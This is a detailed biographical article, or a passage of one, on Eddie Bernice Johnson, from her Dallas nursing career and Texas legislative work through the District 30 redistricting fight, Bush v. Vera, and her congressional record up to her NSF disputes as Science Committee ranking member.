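# Eddie Bernice Johnson: from Dallas nurse to chair of the House Science Committee

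## How did a hospital nurse become a Texas legislator?

Eddie Bernice Johnson (1934–2023) was an American nurse and Democratic politician who represented Dallas, Texas, in the US House of Representatives from January 1993 to January 2023. She was the first registered nurse to serve in Congress. She had earlier served in the Texas House of Representatives (1973–1977), run a regional office of the federal health and education department (1977–1981) and served in the Texas Senate (1987–1993). During her last four years in Congress, she was the first woman and the first African American to chair the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee), which writes bills on civilian research and oversees agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation. The chair comes from the majority party and sets the committee's agenda. Johnson had led the minority party's side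 as ranking member for eight years before Democrats won the House in 2018 and she became chair.

Johnson was probably born in 1934, though some sources give 1935. The later year appears in her official profile in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Current Members* (2023), which she had the chance to review, and Fortune (2024) accordingly reported that she died at 88. But Johnson gave the date as 3 December 1934 in the North Texas State University Oral History Collection's *Interview with Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson* (1974), which Ronald Marcello recorded in 1973. The Texas Tribune's *Former U.S. Rep. Eddie Bernice Johnson, Black Democratic trailblazer, dies at 89* carries a correction to the same date.

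### From Waco to the Dallas VA hospital

Johnson grew up in segregated Waco, Texas, and graduated from the city's only Black high school in 1952. She wanted to be a doctor, but an adviser at a school careers day told her that people did not consider women doctors very feminine, and she settled on nursing. According to Daily Nurse's *Nurses in Congress*, no accredited nursing school in Texas would accept Black students. She went to Indiana instead, on a full scholarship. The train journey took more than a day, and she had to ride in a segregated coach for the southern part.

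Johnson's 1955 nursing diploma came from the Holy Cross Central School of Nursing in South Bend, according to her U.S. House of Representatives profile. Biographers have credited it to different institutions. Armstrong's *Johnson, Eddie Bernice 1935–* names the University of Notre Dame in its main text and St. Mary's College in its summary. Johnson's own description explains the confusion, since she placed the Holy Cross school at St. Mary's College, across the street from Notre Dame.

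After working for a time at a psychiatric hospital in Indianapolis, she looked for work back home. She couldn't work at the Veterans Administration (VA) hospital in Waco, a federal hospital for military veterans, because her father worked there and a rule barred employing relatives together. She applied instead to the VA hospital in Dallas, which hired her. Her interview there in 1956 was scheduled for eight o'clock, but staff didn't see her until about ten. They had read the name "Eddie B Johnson" and expected a white man, she recalled in The Texas Tribune's *As she prepares to leave Congress, Eddie Bernice Johnson fears a rollback*. In the version she gave the Dallas journalist Jim Schutze in 1985, the hospital had already accepted her and staff were shocked when she arrived.

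Johnson worked at a Dallas hospital from 1956 to 1972. She began as a staff nurse on the wards, for a time on the midnight shift, and later took a year's leave to finish a bachelor's degree at Texas Christian University (TCU) in Fort Worth. SNAC's *Johnson, Eddie Bernice, 1934-*, an entry in an archival directory, dates her promotion to chief psychiatric nurse to 1967, the year of the degree, so she held that post for about five years. The Truth About Nursing's *The New York Times on the life of nurse Eddie Bernice Johnson* (2024) and a TCU alumni profile mistakenly give her the title for all 16 years. She was the first Black woman at the hospital to hold it. She also helped to organise the hospital's first union after noticing that Black employees needed far more credentials than their white counterparts, though as a supervisor she could not join it.

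A few years into the job, Johnson went downtown to buy an outfit for her college roommate's wedding. She could not try on hats, or shoes in some stores, and could try on only the clothes that staff chose to bring to the dressing room. After the wedding, she and other women from her YWCA chapter formed a group called "50 Sensitive Black Women" and organised a boycott of the Dallas department stores. To enforce it, they recruited the Dallas Weekly, a Black newspaper, which printed photographs of people who broke the boycott. Neiman Marcus, the luxury retailer, was the first store to open fully to Black customers, and others followed. Johnson recalled these events about sixty years later. The Texas Tribune obituary has a gentler story, in which she befriended a white saleswoman who welcomed her into the store.

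### Two obstacles to running

Through the 1960s Johnson spent her spare time working on other people's campaigns, mostly for Black candidates who lost. In 1967, while home for the weekend from her degree course, she took her son to a shopping centre to canvass for a school board candidate. Hardly anyone was there, so she started knocking on doors in the streets behind it. On election night in 1970, Zan Holmes, a Black state representative she had known since their schooldays in Waco, told her he would like her to succeed him, and they both laughed it off.

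The Hatch Act, a federal law, bars government employees from running in partisan elections, so Johnson would have to resign as a VA nurse before she could run. She had been supporting herself and her son on that salary since her divorce in 1970.

Neiman Marcus offered Johnson a job on condition that she run for the legislature, and she accepted in February 1972. The offer is usually credited to Stanley Marcus, the head of the store, but Johnson told the North Texas State University Oral History Collection a year later that she had discussed the job with Dennis Worrell, the vice-president for personnel. By her account, Worrell made the offer before Marcus had met her. She suspected that the approach began with a relative of her friend Shirley Miller who worked in the store's public relations office. She told Worrell that she would take the job only if she decided to run. "But we expect you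 to run," he replied, and promised that she could keep the job if she lost. Marcus later telephoned to endorse the arrangement and assured her that it carried no political strings. He may still have had her in mind before the offer, since Schutze wrote in the Dallas Observer that Marcus claimed to have spotted her as a future leader soon after she came to Dallas.

Johnson's job at Neiman Marcus paid $12,000 a year, less than the hospital had. After her election, she earned $4,800 a year as a Texas legislator, and from March 1973 Neiman Marcus made up the difference to keep her total income at $12,000. Few single parents could have afforded to serve without such an employer.

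The other obstacle was Dallas County's election system. The 1971 state House map kept the county as one multimember district, so candidates ran for a particular seat but had to win a countywide vote. A candidate with overwhelming support in Black neighbourhoods would still lose if the white majority voted the other way. Johnson recalled that the Black candidates who did win were usually the "one acceptable black on a slate", and that the slate's backers paid for the campaign. In a single-member district, only residents of that district elect its legislator, so voters who live close together can choose their own.

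Holmes rang Johnson on a Friday and asked her to fill a room by Tuesday for a meeting about suing the state. She spent the weekend phoning about 56 organisations and another 25 or 30 people. She then took the resulting petition from group to group, and went door to door to raise money for the case. Oscar Mauzy, the state senator whose seat she would later hold, had already filed a suit, and her group joined it. In January 1972 a court struck down parts of the map for diluting minority votes and replaced them with single-member districts. Johnson's home fell in District 33-O, where she recalled that about 56 per cent of residents were Black.

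### The 1972 campaign

She still nearly didn't run. A caucus of Black Dallas residents met to agree on candidates for the new seats and, after a quarrel about how Johnson's name had got on the list, endorsed Marcus Ranger over her. Johnson congratulated him and began organising for him. On the day of the filing deadline, Ranger decided not to file. At 5.20 that afternoon Sim Stokes, a former Dallas Cowboys player who worked as a credit analyst at a bank, telephoned to say she had until six o'clock to register at the Adolphus Hotel. She set out in a borrowed car she thought was nearly out of petrol, left it in a car park three blocks from the hotel because of the traffic, and handed in the form with seconds to spare. Stokes became her campaign manager.

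A veteran of the slate system told Johnson that she would need no more than $300 for her campaign. She spent about $5,300, still little compared with the $30,000 spent by a distant relative who won a seat in Houston that year. Her largest contribution came from her church, which took up two collections. Sarah Hughes, a judge who had urged her to run, gave more than any other individual. Johnson said that Hughes gave the money through intermediaries so that the judge's name would not appear in the campaign report.

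Johnson ran the campaign from her house and garage. Stokes scheduled her to visit forty houses a day, many of them on unpaved streets. She knocked on doors only in the Black areas and introduced herself to the white precincts by post. On Sundays she went to four or five churches. Some ministers disapproved of a woman candidate and left her off the programme, so she waited until they asked visitors to stand, then walked to the front and took the microphone.

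Two of Johnson's three opponents were white, and both endorsed her after losing in the first primary. Her most serious rival was Berlaind Brashear, a Black lawyer and Dallas native who had run before and who, according to Johnson, had testified against single-member districts. Johnson, a divorced nurse from Waco, found Black women the hardest group to persuade because many were lukewarm about the women's movement. In churches, she replied that nobody had questioned her sex when she asked the city council to pave their streets.

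No candidate won the primary outright, so Johnson and Brashear went to a runoff in June. By then Stokes had started a government job in Washington, and he advised Johnson by telephone and flew in at weekends. Johnson addressed much of a 35,000-piece mailing herself and went days with almost no sleep. The unions had endorsed her but expected her to lose, and they gave little help until the last week, when steelworkers assembled and put up 1,000 yard signs. At half past eight on the night of the runoff, a local radio station called the result a landslide for Johnson. She had no opponent in the general election, and on 7 November 1972 she became the first Black woman from Dallas to win public office.

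### The Texas House, 1973–1977

Newcomers held 77 of the 150 seats when the House met in January 1973. The incoming speaker, Price Daniel, asked Johnson to second his nomination, and by her account no Black member had ever addressed the full chamber on an opening day. She believed he asked her because he had promised balanced representation and needed someone who was new, female and Black. Daniel also chose her for the new Calendars Committee, which decided whether and when bills reached the floor. Individual members could hold bills back, and for at least a couple of months Johnson held one that would reinstate the death penalty, until Daniel asked her to let it go.

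Senfronia Thompson of Houston was the other Black woman who won a Texas House seat in 1972. In November 2026, Thompson said she had the 76 votes needed to become the first woman and first Black speaker (Guo, 2026, *Senfronia Thompson says she has the votes to become the first woman*), but the House does not vote until January 2027.

In 1973 the Texas House had eight Black members: Johnson, Thompson and six men. After the election Johnson invited the others to her home, and the Texas Legislative Black Caucus grew out of those meetings. The members gave up some of their own committee preferences so that the group would have someone on as many committees as possible. They also divided up bills by subject, with Johnson watching health and mental health, Thompson education, and Craig Washington, a Houston lawyer, the penal code. They did not vote as a bloc, but they had a rule that a member who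 could not go along with the majority would not argue against it. Johnson, whom the others regarded as the peacemaker, thought this rule kept them far more united than the five women in the House ever were.

The five women did unite behind a 1973 bill against sex discrimination in lending, standing together on the House floor to support it. At the time, married women in Texas could get credit only in their husbands' names. Later profiles fairly list the bill among Johnson's causes, but its main sponsor was Sarah Weddington, the lawyer who had argued *Roe v. Wade*. Johnson helped by persuading the group's most cautious member, the conservative Kay Bailey, later US Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison.

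That September Johnson said that the state comptroller, Robert Calvert, discriminated in employment, since few women or members of minorities worked for him. She called on him to resign and raised the possibility of impeachment, and he responded publicly with a racial slur. Newspapers covered the dispute at length. The two eventually met to talk it out, and Johnson said that they had a "very pleasant relationship" afterwards. She later told an interviewer that she had always wanted to know how people came to hold such attitudes.

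Johnson went on to chair the Labor Committee in the Texas House. According to her U.S. House of Representatives profile, she was the first woman to lead a major Texas House committee.

### Federal office and business

Johnson earned a master's degree in public administration from Southern Methodist University in 1976. She resigned her seat the next year, during her third term, when President Jimmy Carter appointed her a regional director of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the forerunner of the Department of Health and Human Services. Her region, Region VI, covered Texas and four neighbouring states.

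Sources give three different dates for when Johnson left the post to which Carter had appointed her. The official House profile and SNAC both give 1981, which is almost certainly right. Armstrong lists the post as ending in 1979, but also has Johnson leaving public service when Ronald Reagan replaced Carter in January 1981. *Eddie Bernice Johnson*, from Iowa State University's Catt Center, gives 1986, the year she next won an election, but Reagan's administration is unlikely to have kept a Carter appointee that long.

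While out of office, Johnson founded Eddie Bernice Johnson and Associates, which helped companies expand in Dallas or move there. From 1981 to 1987 she also worked as assistant to the president of Sammons Enterprises, a Dallas company. She won a seat in the Texas Senate in 1986 and used it to draw a new congressional district in 1991. Her firm continued while she served in the Senate, and in 1988 it began managing concessions at Dallas-Fort Worth airport.

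## How did she draw and win the district she represented?

Johnson was elected to the Texas Senate in 1986, becoming the first woman to represent Dallas there and the city's first Black senator since Reconstruction. She joined the Education and Finance committees and chaired the Finance subcommittee on health and human services. According to Armstrong's *Johnson, Eddie Bernice 1935–*, her interest in health care led her to write bills that prohibited discrimination against people with AIDS and improved their access to treatment. She also wrote a fair housing act that would strengthen the existing law and create a commission to investigate complaints. Another of her housing bills let cities repair substandard homes at the landlord's expense.

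She sponsored a bill that set goals for the state's business with "socially-disadvantaged" firms. Ron Kirk, who then ran lobbying for the Dallas city government and later became mayor, told The Texas Tribune that others had worked on minority contracting for 10 or 12 years before Johnson negotiated a bill across party lines. Kirk was a longtime family friend, so his praise may be generous. In 1992 she held hearings on complaints of unfair bidding for work on the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator then under construction south of Dallas.

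### Drawing District 30

The 1990 census gave Texas three more seats in the US House, raising its delegation from 27 to 30. Only one of the 27 sitting members was Black. Black and Hispanic residents had accounted for about four-fifths of Dallas County's population growth in the 1980s. Legislators from both parties agreed early on that the county should have a district where Black voters could elect the candidate they wanted.

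The Voting Rights Act, the 1965 federal law against racial discrimination in voting, pushed them the same way. Section 2, as Congress amended it in 1982, lets voters challenge a map that dilutes a minority's votes, whatever its drafters intended. Section 5 required Texas, because of its history of discrimination, to get federal approval ("preclearance") before it changed any voting rule or boundary. According to Ebaugh's *Refining the Racial Gerrymandering Claim* (1997), states feared Section 2 lawsuits when they redrew their districts after the 1990 census. Meanwhile, the Justice Department withheld preclearance to press them for more districts in which minorities were the majority.

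Johnson chaired the Texas Senate's subcommittee on congressional districts and planned to run for the Dallas seat herself. The fullest account of how she drew the district is a 1994 trial court opinion, which the Attorney General of Texas reprinted in *Richards v Vera Appeal Appendix to Jurisdictional Statement* (1994). A Senate staff member testified that the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, wanted Johnson to draw her own district and made clear that the Senate would support what she wanted in Dallas.

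Her first version, Plan C500, came out in May 1991. It had a Black majority, kept identifiable Dallas neighbourhoods whole and split no voting precincts. Minority voters did not object, but members of Congress did. The plan moved the home of Martin Frost, a Democrat, out of his District 24 and into the new seat, and it put five other congressmen in districts they did not represent. Johnson soon dropped it.

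Johnson could hardly avoid a fight with neighbouring Democrats over voters. Each district needed about 566,000 people. Black residents who took part in the process insisted that at least half the people in the new district be Black, because they saw little sign that Black and Hispanic voters in Dallas supported the same candidates. That required about 283,000 Black residents, and all of Dallas County had only 362,000. Much of the area she needed lay in the districts of Frost and another Democrat, John Bryant, who both wanted to keep those voters. In a letter to the Justice Department that August, Johnson explained that they wanted them because about 97 per cent of Black residents of the Dallas–Fort Worth area who voted in a primary chose the Democratic one.

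The final map, which the governor signed on 29 August 1991, divided the disputed neighbourhoods among the three politicians. District 30 was 50.0 per cent Black and 17.1 per cent Hispanic. Only half of its voting-age residents lived in its core around South Dallas. Seven segments spread out from the core, reaching north into Collin County and west to the edge of Tarrant County. They followed the Trinity River bottom to link scattered Black neighbourhoods and left out the wealthy white enclaves of Highland Park and University Park. Frost's home sat in a small notch in the district's edge, and Bryant's was just across the line. Johnson testified that Black families had been moving out of the old core for a decade and that the segments followed them.

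### Criticism and the 1992 election

Democrats complained that the map took away constituents they needed for re-election, while Republicans called it "dead on arrival" in federal court. The Justice Department precleared it in November 1991, but said this did not imply that districts of such an "extraordinarily convoluted nature" were otherwise lawful.

The press was harsher. Texas Monthly, in *The Best and the Worst Legislators 1991* (1991), named Johnson one of the ten worst, a list it kept for members who seemed to personify the legislature's failings. The magazine compared her to "a two-year-old child on a white silk sofa" with new marker pens and accused her of "glowering hostility". A Wall Street Journal editorial argued that such complicated district lines "destroy the idea of a political community" and predicted that some voters would not learn which district they lived in until the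 first campaign mail arrived. After Johnson announced her candidacy, opponents accused her of rigging the boundaries to elect herself.

Johnson told USA Today that "black voters basically have been split up and used to elect others". She denied drawing the seat for her own gain and told the Dallas Morning News that she had wanted a district "that any black could win in".

Plan C500 supports part of that reply. Johnson would have been a strong candidate in the compact district too, so her ambition does not explain why the final lines were so contorted. Her bargaining with Frost and Bryant explains much more. She testified that she had picked "performing" Black neighbourhoods, where she expected high turnout, and left the "nonperforming" ones to the two incumbents. Fred Blair, a Black state representative from Dallas, said the map's drafters had looked for stable areas of homeowners because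 they needed a seat that was winnable with a population only half Black.

In 1992 Johnson won the Democratic primary with 92 per cent of the vote. She took 72 per cent in the general election, according to *Black Americans in Congress*, a House reference work, and became the first woman and the first Black person to represent North Texas in Congress.

### *Bush v. Vera*

Republicans had sued over the map in 1991 and lost, arguing that it sacrificed minority voters to save white Democrats. In January 1994 six Texas voters challenged 24 of the 30 districts on different grounds. They relied on *Shaw v. Reno*, a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court first let voters challenge a district as a racial gerrymander, meaning one whose lines legislators drew mainly by race. The Court reasoned that such a district reinforces racial stereotypes and signals to its representative that one group matters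 more than the rest.

A three-judge court struck down District 30 and two Houston districts in August 1994. It let most of the other oddly shaped districts stand because legislators had drawn them mainly to protect incumbents. Texas appealed directly to the Supreme Court, and the case became *Bush v. Vera* after George W. Bush succeeded Ann Richards as governor.

According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Bush, Governor of Texas, et al. v. Vera et al* (1996), challengers had to prove that race was "the predominant factor" behind the district lines, meaning that legislators had subordinated ordinary principles such as compactness to it. Merely taking race into account was not enough. If race did predominate, the district had to survive strict scrutiny, which required the state to have a compelling reason for using race and to tailor the district narrowly to that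 reason.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the main opinion, which was a plurality because only two colleagues joined it. In Ebaugh's reading, the plurality treated the state's mapping software, REDAPPL, as the most significant evidence about District 30. REDAPPL displayed the racial make-up of every census block but had election results only for whole precincts. When mapmakers split a precinct, as they often did in Dallas, they could see the race of the people on each side of the new line but not how they had voted. Chris Sharman, the main technician, testified that the racial totals changed on screen with every move and that "you can't ignore it."

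One of Texas's two other explanations for the shape was that District 30 united urban communities with shared media and transport links. The plurality rejected this because legislators had largely lacked the supporting data when they drew the map, and because these links distinguished the district from its surroundings much less well than race did.

The more serious defence was that the lines were drawn to protect incumbents, a long-standing aim in Texas, and that Democrats had fought over Black voters only because they voted Democratic. The plurality accepted that incumbents had influenced the map. But it agreed with the trial judges that race had mattered more, and that mapmakers had often used race as a proxy for politics, which itself required strict scrutiny. The trial judges had written that Texas could not treat people as Black when it moved them into District 30 and as mere "Democrats"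 when it placed them in a neighbouring district.

Johnson's own statements were part of the evidence. In the earlier Republican suit, she testified that she had promised Black residents a safe district and "did not intend to go home without that". Asked whether the map had helped Frost or Bryant, she said she "wouldn't do anything but look out for Black voters". In the 1994 case, she attributed a much larger role to the incumbents and said she could have drawn a more compact Black-majority district without them. She also said her team had studied local votes on rapid transit and school bonds to find people with common interests, whatever their colour.

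The trial judges said the two accounts seemed "starkly at odds" at first glance. Each suited the lawsuit in which she gave it, since the first challengers said the map neglected minorities and the second said it sorted people by race. Still, what she said in August 1991, before she testified in either case, also supports the later account. She told the Senate that incumbents had in effect drawn their own districts, and her letter to the Justice Department described how the lines kept changing to spread Black voters among Democratic incumbents. She, Frost and Bryant were all seeking Black voters.

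The plurality then considered whether the Voting Rights Act could justify the result. It assumed that avoiding a Section 2 violation was a compelling reason. But a Section 2 claim requires a minority group large and geographically compact enough to form a majority in a single-member district. The plurality held that the Act does not require a race-based district that is not "reasonably compact". Section 5 did not justify the result either, because it protects existing minority representation and District 30 was new.

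Texas had conceded much of this at oral argument in December 1995. The state's lawyer, Javier Aguilar, agreed that more compact districts with minority majorities were possible, according to the transcript, *George W. Bush, Governor of Texas, et al., Appellants v. Al Vera* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1995). He said the legislature would have refused them because Texas would have lost some of its sitting congressmen. One justice observed drily that "incumbency protection in Texas" seemed to cover a state senator who wanted to move to Congress.

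The Court ruled five to four against the districts on 13 June 1996. Justices Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia supplied the other two votes in the majority, but they wanted strict scrutiny for every majority-minority district that a legislature draws deliberately. O'Connor disagreed, and added in a separate opinion that complying with Section 2 is a compelling interest. The four dissenters also accepted that legislators could sometimes deliberately create such districts. A majority of the Court was therefore open to a deliberately drawn Black-majority seat in Dallas, and Johnson's compact Plan C500 would have stood a much better chance than the map that replaced it.

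Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that mapmakers had drawn District 30 mainly to protect incumbents, rather than on the basis of race, and that the Constitution does not require compact districts. Even if they had used race to predict party, he thought this was rational because race often does indicate how people vote. Johnson's 97 per cent figure suggests that he was right about that, but in the plurality's view a state that sorts voters by race needs a special justification even when it predicts their politics correctly.

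Justice David Souter, also dissenting, doubted that anyone had suffered a definable injury. He complained that legislators still could not tell in advance which districts courts would uphold, and said the Court should either adopt a measurable test of shape or abandon such claims.

### The redrawn district

By the time of the ruling, Texas parties had held their 1996 primaries in the old districts. In August the three-judge court redrew 13 districts, including Johnson's, and set aside the primary results in them. Candidates of all parties ran on one ballot in November, with a December runoff wherever nobody won a majority. Minorities made up a smaller share of Johnson's new district, but she won 55 per cent of the vote and avoided a runoff.

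This was the lowest share of her congressional career, though she faced other Democrats as well as Republicans. In 1998, after ordinary party primaries returned, she won 72 per cent, the same as in 1992. She won more than 70 per cent in every general election through 2020, and more than 90 per cent in some years when no Republican stood.

These results weaken the claim that she needed the original lines to keep her seat. They are less useful for judging whether she needed those lines to win it first, because by 1996 she had the advantages of an incumbent. Texas also changed its congressional map several more times before she retired, so only the elections from 1996 to 2000 used the court's version of the district.

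District 30 now covers mostly southern Dallas County and a small part of Tarrant County, according to CBS News' *Democrat Frederick Douglas Haynes III wins Texas' 30th Congressional District race* (2026). Its lines come from a map that Republican legislators passed in 2025 to win five more seats. They flipped only one of the five in November 2026 and lost two they already held, according to Birenbaum's *Texas Republicans' gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (2026). Texas no longer needs federal preclearance for its maps, because the Supreme Court struck down the formula behind that requirement in 2013. In 2026 the Court narrowed Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*, rejecting a second majority-Black district in Louisiana. States therefore have less room than in 1996 to cite the Act as a reason for drawing a district like Johnson's.

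## What did she do in the House before she chaired a full committee?

Johnson arrived in Washington in January 1993 hoping for a seat on a committee that dealt with health. Her party put her on the transport committee and the Science Committee instead, and she stayed on both for 30 years.

The majority party in the House decides which bills get a hearing or a vote. Democrats held the majority in 1993–1995, 2007–2011 and 2019–2023, a third of Johnson's time there. For 20 of the 26 years before she chaired a full committee, she could propose bills and bargain over them, but Republicans controlled the agenda.

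### Transport, water and health

The transport committee was useful even to members of the minority party, because its big bills pay for roads, bridges and railways in both parties' districts. Johnson used her seat to win federal money for Dallas Area Rapid Transit (DART), the region's bus and light rail authority, which voters had created with a local sales tax a decade earlier. She told The Texas Tribune that DART had been her "baby from the first day" she got to Congress. Colin Allred, a Dallas Democrat who joined the committee in 2019, said she was the one who knew how the area's projects had begun and what was holding them up. Dallas renamed its Union Station, where facilities had been segregated for decades, after her in 2019.

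She also pressed for new bridges over the Trinity River in Dallas. A 2005 transport law that she cosponsored included more than $77 million for bridge construction in the city, according to her U.S. House of Representatives profile. The Margaret Hunt Hill Bridge opened in March 2012.

When Democrats regained the House in 2007, Johnson became chair of the transport committee's Subcommittee on Water Resources and Environment, the first woman and first African American in that post. That year she helped steer the Water Resources Development Act through Congress. It covered flood control, river dredging, and coastal and wetland restoration across the country. The act authorized projects and set spending levels, but Congress still had to fund them through separate appropriations.

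President George W. Bush vetoed the bill that November because of its cost, about $23 billion. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the House voted 361 to 54 to override, the Senate 79 to 14. It was the first Bush veto that Congress overrode, and Congress overrode three more in 2008. Johnson's work on the bill mattered, but the wide margins also show how many Republicans wanted the projects in their own states and districts.

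Johnson had much less success with health, the subject she knew best. She repeatedly introduced bills to create a National Nurse for Public Health. The nurse would have worked with the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesperson, to set national health priorities. Johnson was still trying in 2017 and 2019, but none of the bills passed. Other committees handled most health legislation, so she had no vote at the committee stage, where such bills usually fail.

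### The NAFTA vote

Johnson's first big controversy in Congress was over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed most trade barriers between the United States, Canada and Mexico. She took a long time to decide how to vote. That August, The Texas Observer (1993) reprinted her remark, "I don't know if it's a good idea or a bad idea". She voted for the agreement in November, when the House approved it by 234 to 200, with 102 Democrats in favour and 156 against, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NAFTA Final Approval Assured in Wake of House Vote* (1993).

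She told the Dallas Morning News that she supported NAFTA because every employer she had visited in her area had assured her it would bring more jobs. Much of the city's business depended on exports to Mexico. Employers who wanted the agreement had an interest in telling her so, but her position on trade was consistent, and in 2000 she also voted to normalise trade relations with China.

Shortly before the NAFTA vote, a reporter for The Journal of Commerce wrote that Johnson had given her support in exchange for two C-17 military transport aircraft to be built in her district. Opponents of NAFTA circulated the article and accused her and the Clinton administration of bribery. Johnson denied any deal. Her spokeswoman said the reporter had misunderstood her, but he stood by his story, which quoted Johnson as saying that an official had promised the planes.

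The Christian Science Monitor's *How One 'Pork' Charge Hit the Front Pages* (1993) looked into the claim. Vought Aircraft, a major employer in Johnson's district, made parts for the C-17 as a subcontractor, so it would have gained from a larger order. The Pentagon had ordered four planes and might order two more if satisfied with them. But administration officials and a Democratic congressional aide who knew defence purchasing thought it inconceivable that anyone had promised Johnson the extra two.

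Nobody produced evidence of such a promise beyond the disputed interview, though the officials were unlikely to admit to one, and Clinton did make many concessions to individual members to win the vote. Johnson sent the newspaper a letter and had her spokeswoman drive a copy to the White House. Clinton telephoned the next day, the day of the vote, and offered to write a letter on her behalf, but she declined.

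### The objection to Florida's electoral votes

In her first term Johnson became whip of the Congressional Black Caucus, the organisation of Black members of Congress, and chaired it from 2001 to 2003. Her time as chair began with the dispute over the 2000 presidential election. Bush had won by taking Florida, where his official lead was 537 votes and the Supreme Court had stopped a recount. Johnson travelled to Florida to hear voters' concerns about the result. Many Black voters there believed officials had kept them from voting or had not counted their ballots.

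On 6 January 2001, Congress met to count the electoral votes, with Vice President Al Gore, the losing candidate, presiding. An objection needed the written support of at least one House member and one senator. The two chambers would then debate it separately, and both had to agree before Congress could reject a state's votes.

Johnson and nine other caucus members had signed a letter arguing that Florida's 25 electoral votes "were not regularly given" because more Floridians had voted for Gore, according to the Feminist Majority Foundation's *Congressional Black Caucus Protests FL Electoral Votes*. But no senator would sign. Maxine Waters of California told the House that morning that she had not found one and that the objections might therefore fail, according to the Congressional Record (2001). Johnson later said that some senators had privately told her they were sympathetic.

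News On 6's *As Gore presides, Bush wins* reported that thirteen Democrats, all but two of them caucus members, tried to interrupt the count anyway. Johnson was the fourth to speak. She told Gore that the objection was in writing and that members had received hundreds of thousands of messages, "but we do not have a senator." Gore overruled all the objections, and Johnson led her colleagues out of the chamber.

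Four years later Senator Barbara Boxer did sign an objection to Ohio's votes for Bush, so both chambers had to debate it. Johnson was one of 31 House Democrats who voted for the objection, which failed in both chambers. In January 2021, when Republicans objected to votes for Joe Biden, she voted to count them.

The Texas Tribune asked her in 2022 how her own protest compared with the Republican ones. She said that people who believed an election was wrong should stand up and say so, but that objecting only for the sake of it "if you know you're wrong" was "not right."

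Her test depends on sincerity, which is hard to judge, and a Republican who sincerely believed the 2020 election was stolen would pass it. The losing candidates' roles differed more clearly. PolitiFact quoted a supporter of Donald Trump's impeachment who said that in 2021 "Trump drove those objections", whereas in 2001 Gore had ruled against his own supporters. In 2022 Congress made objections harder by requiring signatures from a fifth of the members of each chamber.

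Johnson later built what she called a "decent" relationship with Bush, partly through Texans she knew in the White House. She credited him with renewing the Voting Rights Act in 2006.

### Iraq and the Armenian genocide

In October 2002, while she still chaired the caucus, Johnson voted against authorising Bush to use force in Iraq, which the House approved by 296 to 133. She told the House that the United States must keep the option of defending itself, but that the administration had not shown "evidence of an imminent threat of attack" that would justify striking alone. She also warned that going to war before trying every peaceful option would lose the country foreign support and divert resources from the fight against terrorism. American inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons that Bush had given as the main reason for the invasion.

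Her denial of the Armenian genocide is much harder to defend. Historians overwhelmingly agree that the Ottoman Empire's mass killing of Armenians, which began in 1915, was genocide. When asked in 2009 whether she acknowledged it, Johnson answered, "No, I don't." In 2017 an interviewer for a film asked if she denied it had occurred, and she replied, "I do deny that." In October 2019 the House voted 405 to 11 to recognise the genocide. Johnson was one of three members who voted "present", which counts neither for nor against.

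### Scholarships for relatives

In August 2010 the Dallas Morning News reported that Johnson had awarded 23 scholarships since 2005 that broke the rules of the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. The foundation gave each caucus member $10,000 a year in donated money to award to students. Members could not choose their own relatives, and recipients had to live or study in the member's district. About a third of Johnson's awards went to two of her grandsons, two great-nephews and the son and daughter of her top aide in Dallas, according to The EDU Ledger's *Congresswoman Repays Foundation for College Scholarships*.

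Johnson said she had broken the rules unknowingly. Fox News' *House's Former Black Caucus Chairwoman Gave Scholarships to Relatives* reports that she admitted recognising the names but said these students needed the money like any other applicant. She said she probably would not have chosen them if there had been more "very worthy applicants in my district". She said she gave awards to students from elsewhere because, as a lone Democrat in a Republican area, she often helped people outside her district.

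Her claim of ignorance is not very convincing. She had once sat on the foundation's board. *Congressional Black Caucus Foundation To Probe Its College Scholarship Program*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, quoted the foundation's lawyer, Amy Goldson, as saying that Johnson's awards involved false certifications. Goldson said the student, the member or someone acting for the member had to certify that the recipient was not a relative, so it remains unclear who made the false ones. Stephen Broden, Johnson's Republican opponent that autumn, then released letters with her signature asking the foundation to send cheques directly to her relatives, although it normally paid the university.

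Within days, Johnson said she had repaid about $31,000. If this covered only the 23 scholarships, it averaged nearly $1,350 each, more than the $1,000 to $1,200 she had said was the usual maximum. In September she handed the choice of future recipients to a committee of five, according to her office's *Congresswoman Johnson Chooses New Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (CBCF) Scholarship Committee* (2010). One member chaired the city's ethics commission.

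The foundation began an audit. Roll Call's *Black Caucus Foundation Will Investigate Scholarships* (2010) reported that the foundation would check whether other members had made similar awards. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution soon reported on scholarships awarded by Sanford Bishop, a Georgia Democrat. The affair did Johnson little lasting political damage. She won re-election in November, and in December House Democrats made her the ranking member of the Science Committee.

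### Ranking member, 2010–2018

Johnson was the first woman and first African American to be the committee's ranking member. With Republicans in charge, her own bills had little chance of passing. In 2012 she proposed grants to help more students from underrepresented minorities earn science and engineering degrees. The next year she and Donna Edwards, a Maryland Democrat, proposed a national park on the Moon to mark the Apollo landing sites. Neither bill became law.

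She had more influence as a critic of Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee from 2013. Their longest dispute concerned the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. The NSF asks outside specialists to review each proposal and promises to keep their comments confidential. In April 2013 Smith asked to see the reviews of five social science projects. He wrote in his letter, which NASA Watch published, that he was concerned about how closely some grants met the NSF's standard of "intellectual merit".

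Johnson wrote to Smith the next day. She called the request the first step towards destroying merit review and bringing political pressure into research funding. She argued that only scientists with relevant expertise could judge a proposal and that politicians, even a committee chair, "cannot be 'peers'", according to The Monkey Cage's *Eddie Bernice Johnson vs Lamar Smith on the NSF* (2013). The NSF refused to hand over the comments but offered to explain how it chose projects. The American Physical Society (2013) reported that Smith's staff called the refusal a "bump in the road".

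Smith went on to ask for files on another 20 grants in 2014, and then 30 more, according to COSSA's *Congresswoman Johnson Defends NSF's Merit Review Process*. The NSF's director, France Córdova, agreed to a compromise. Smith's staff could read the files at the agency's headquarters and take notes but not copy them, and the NSF would remove the reviewers' names.

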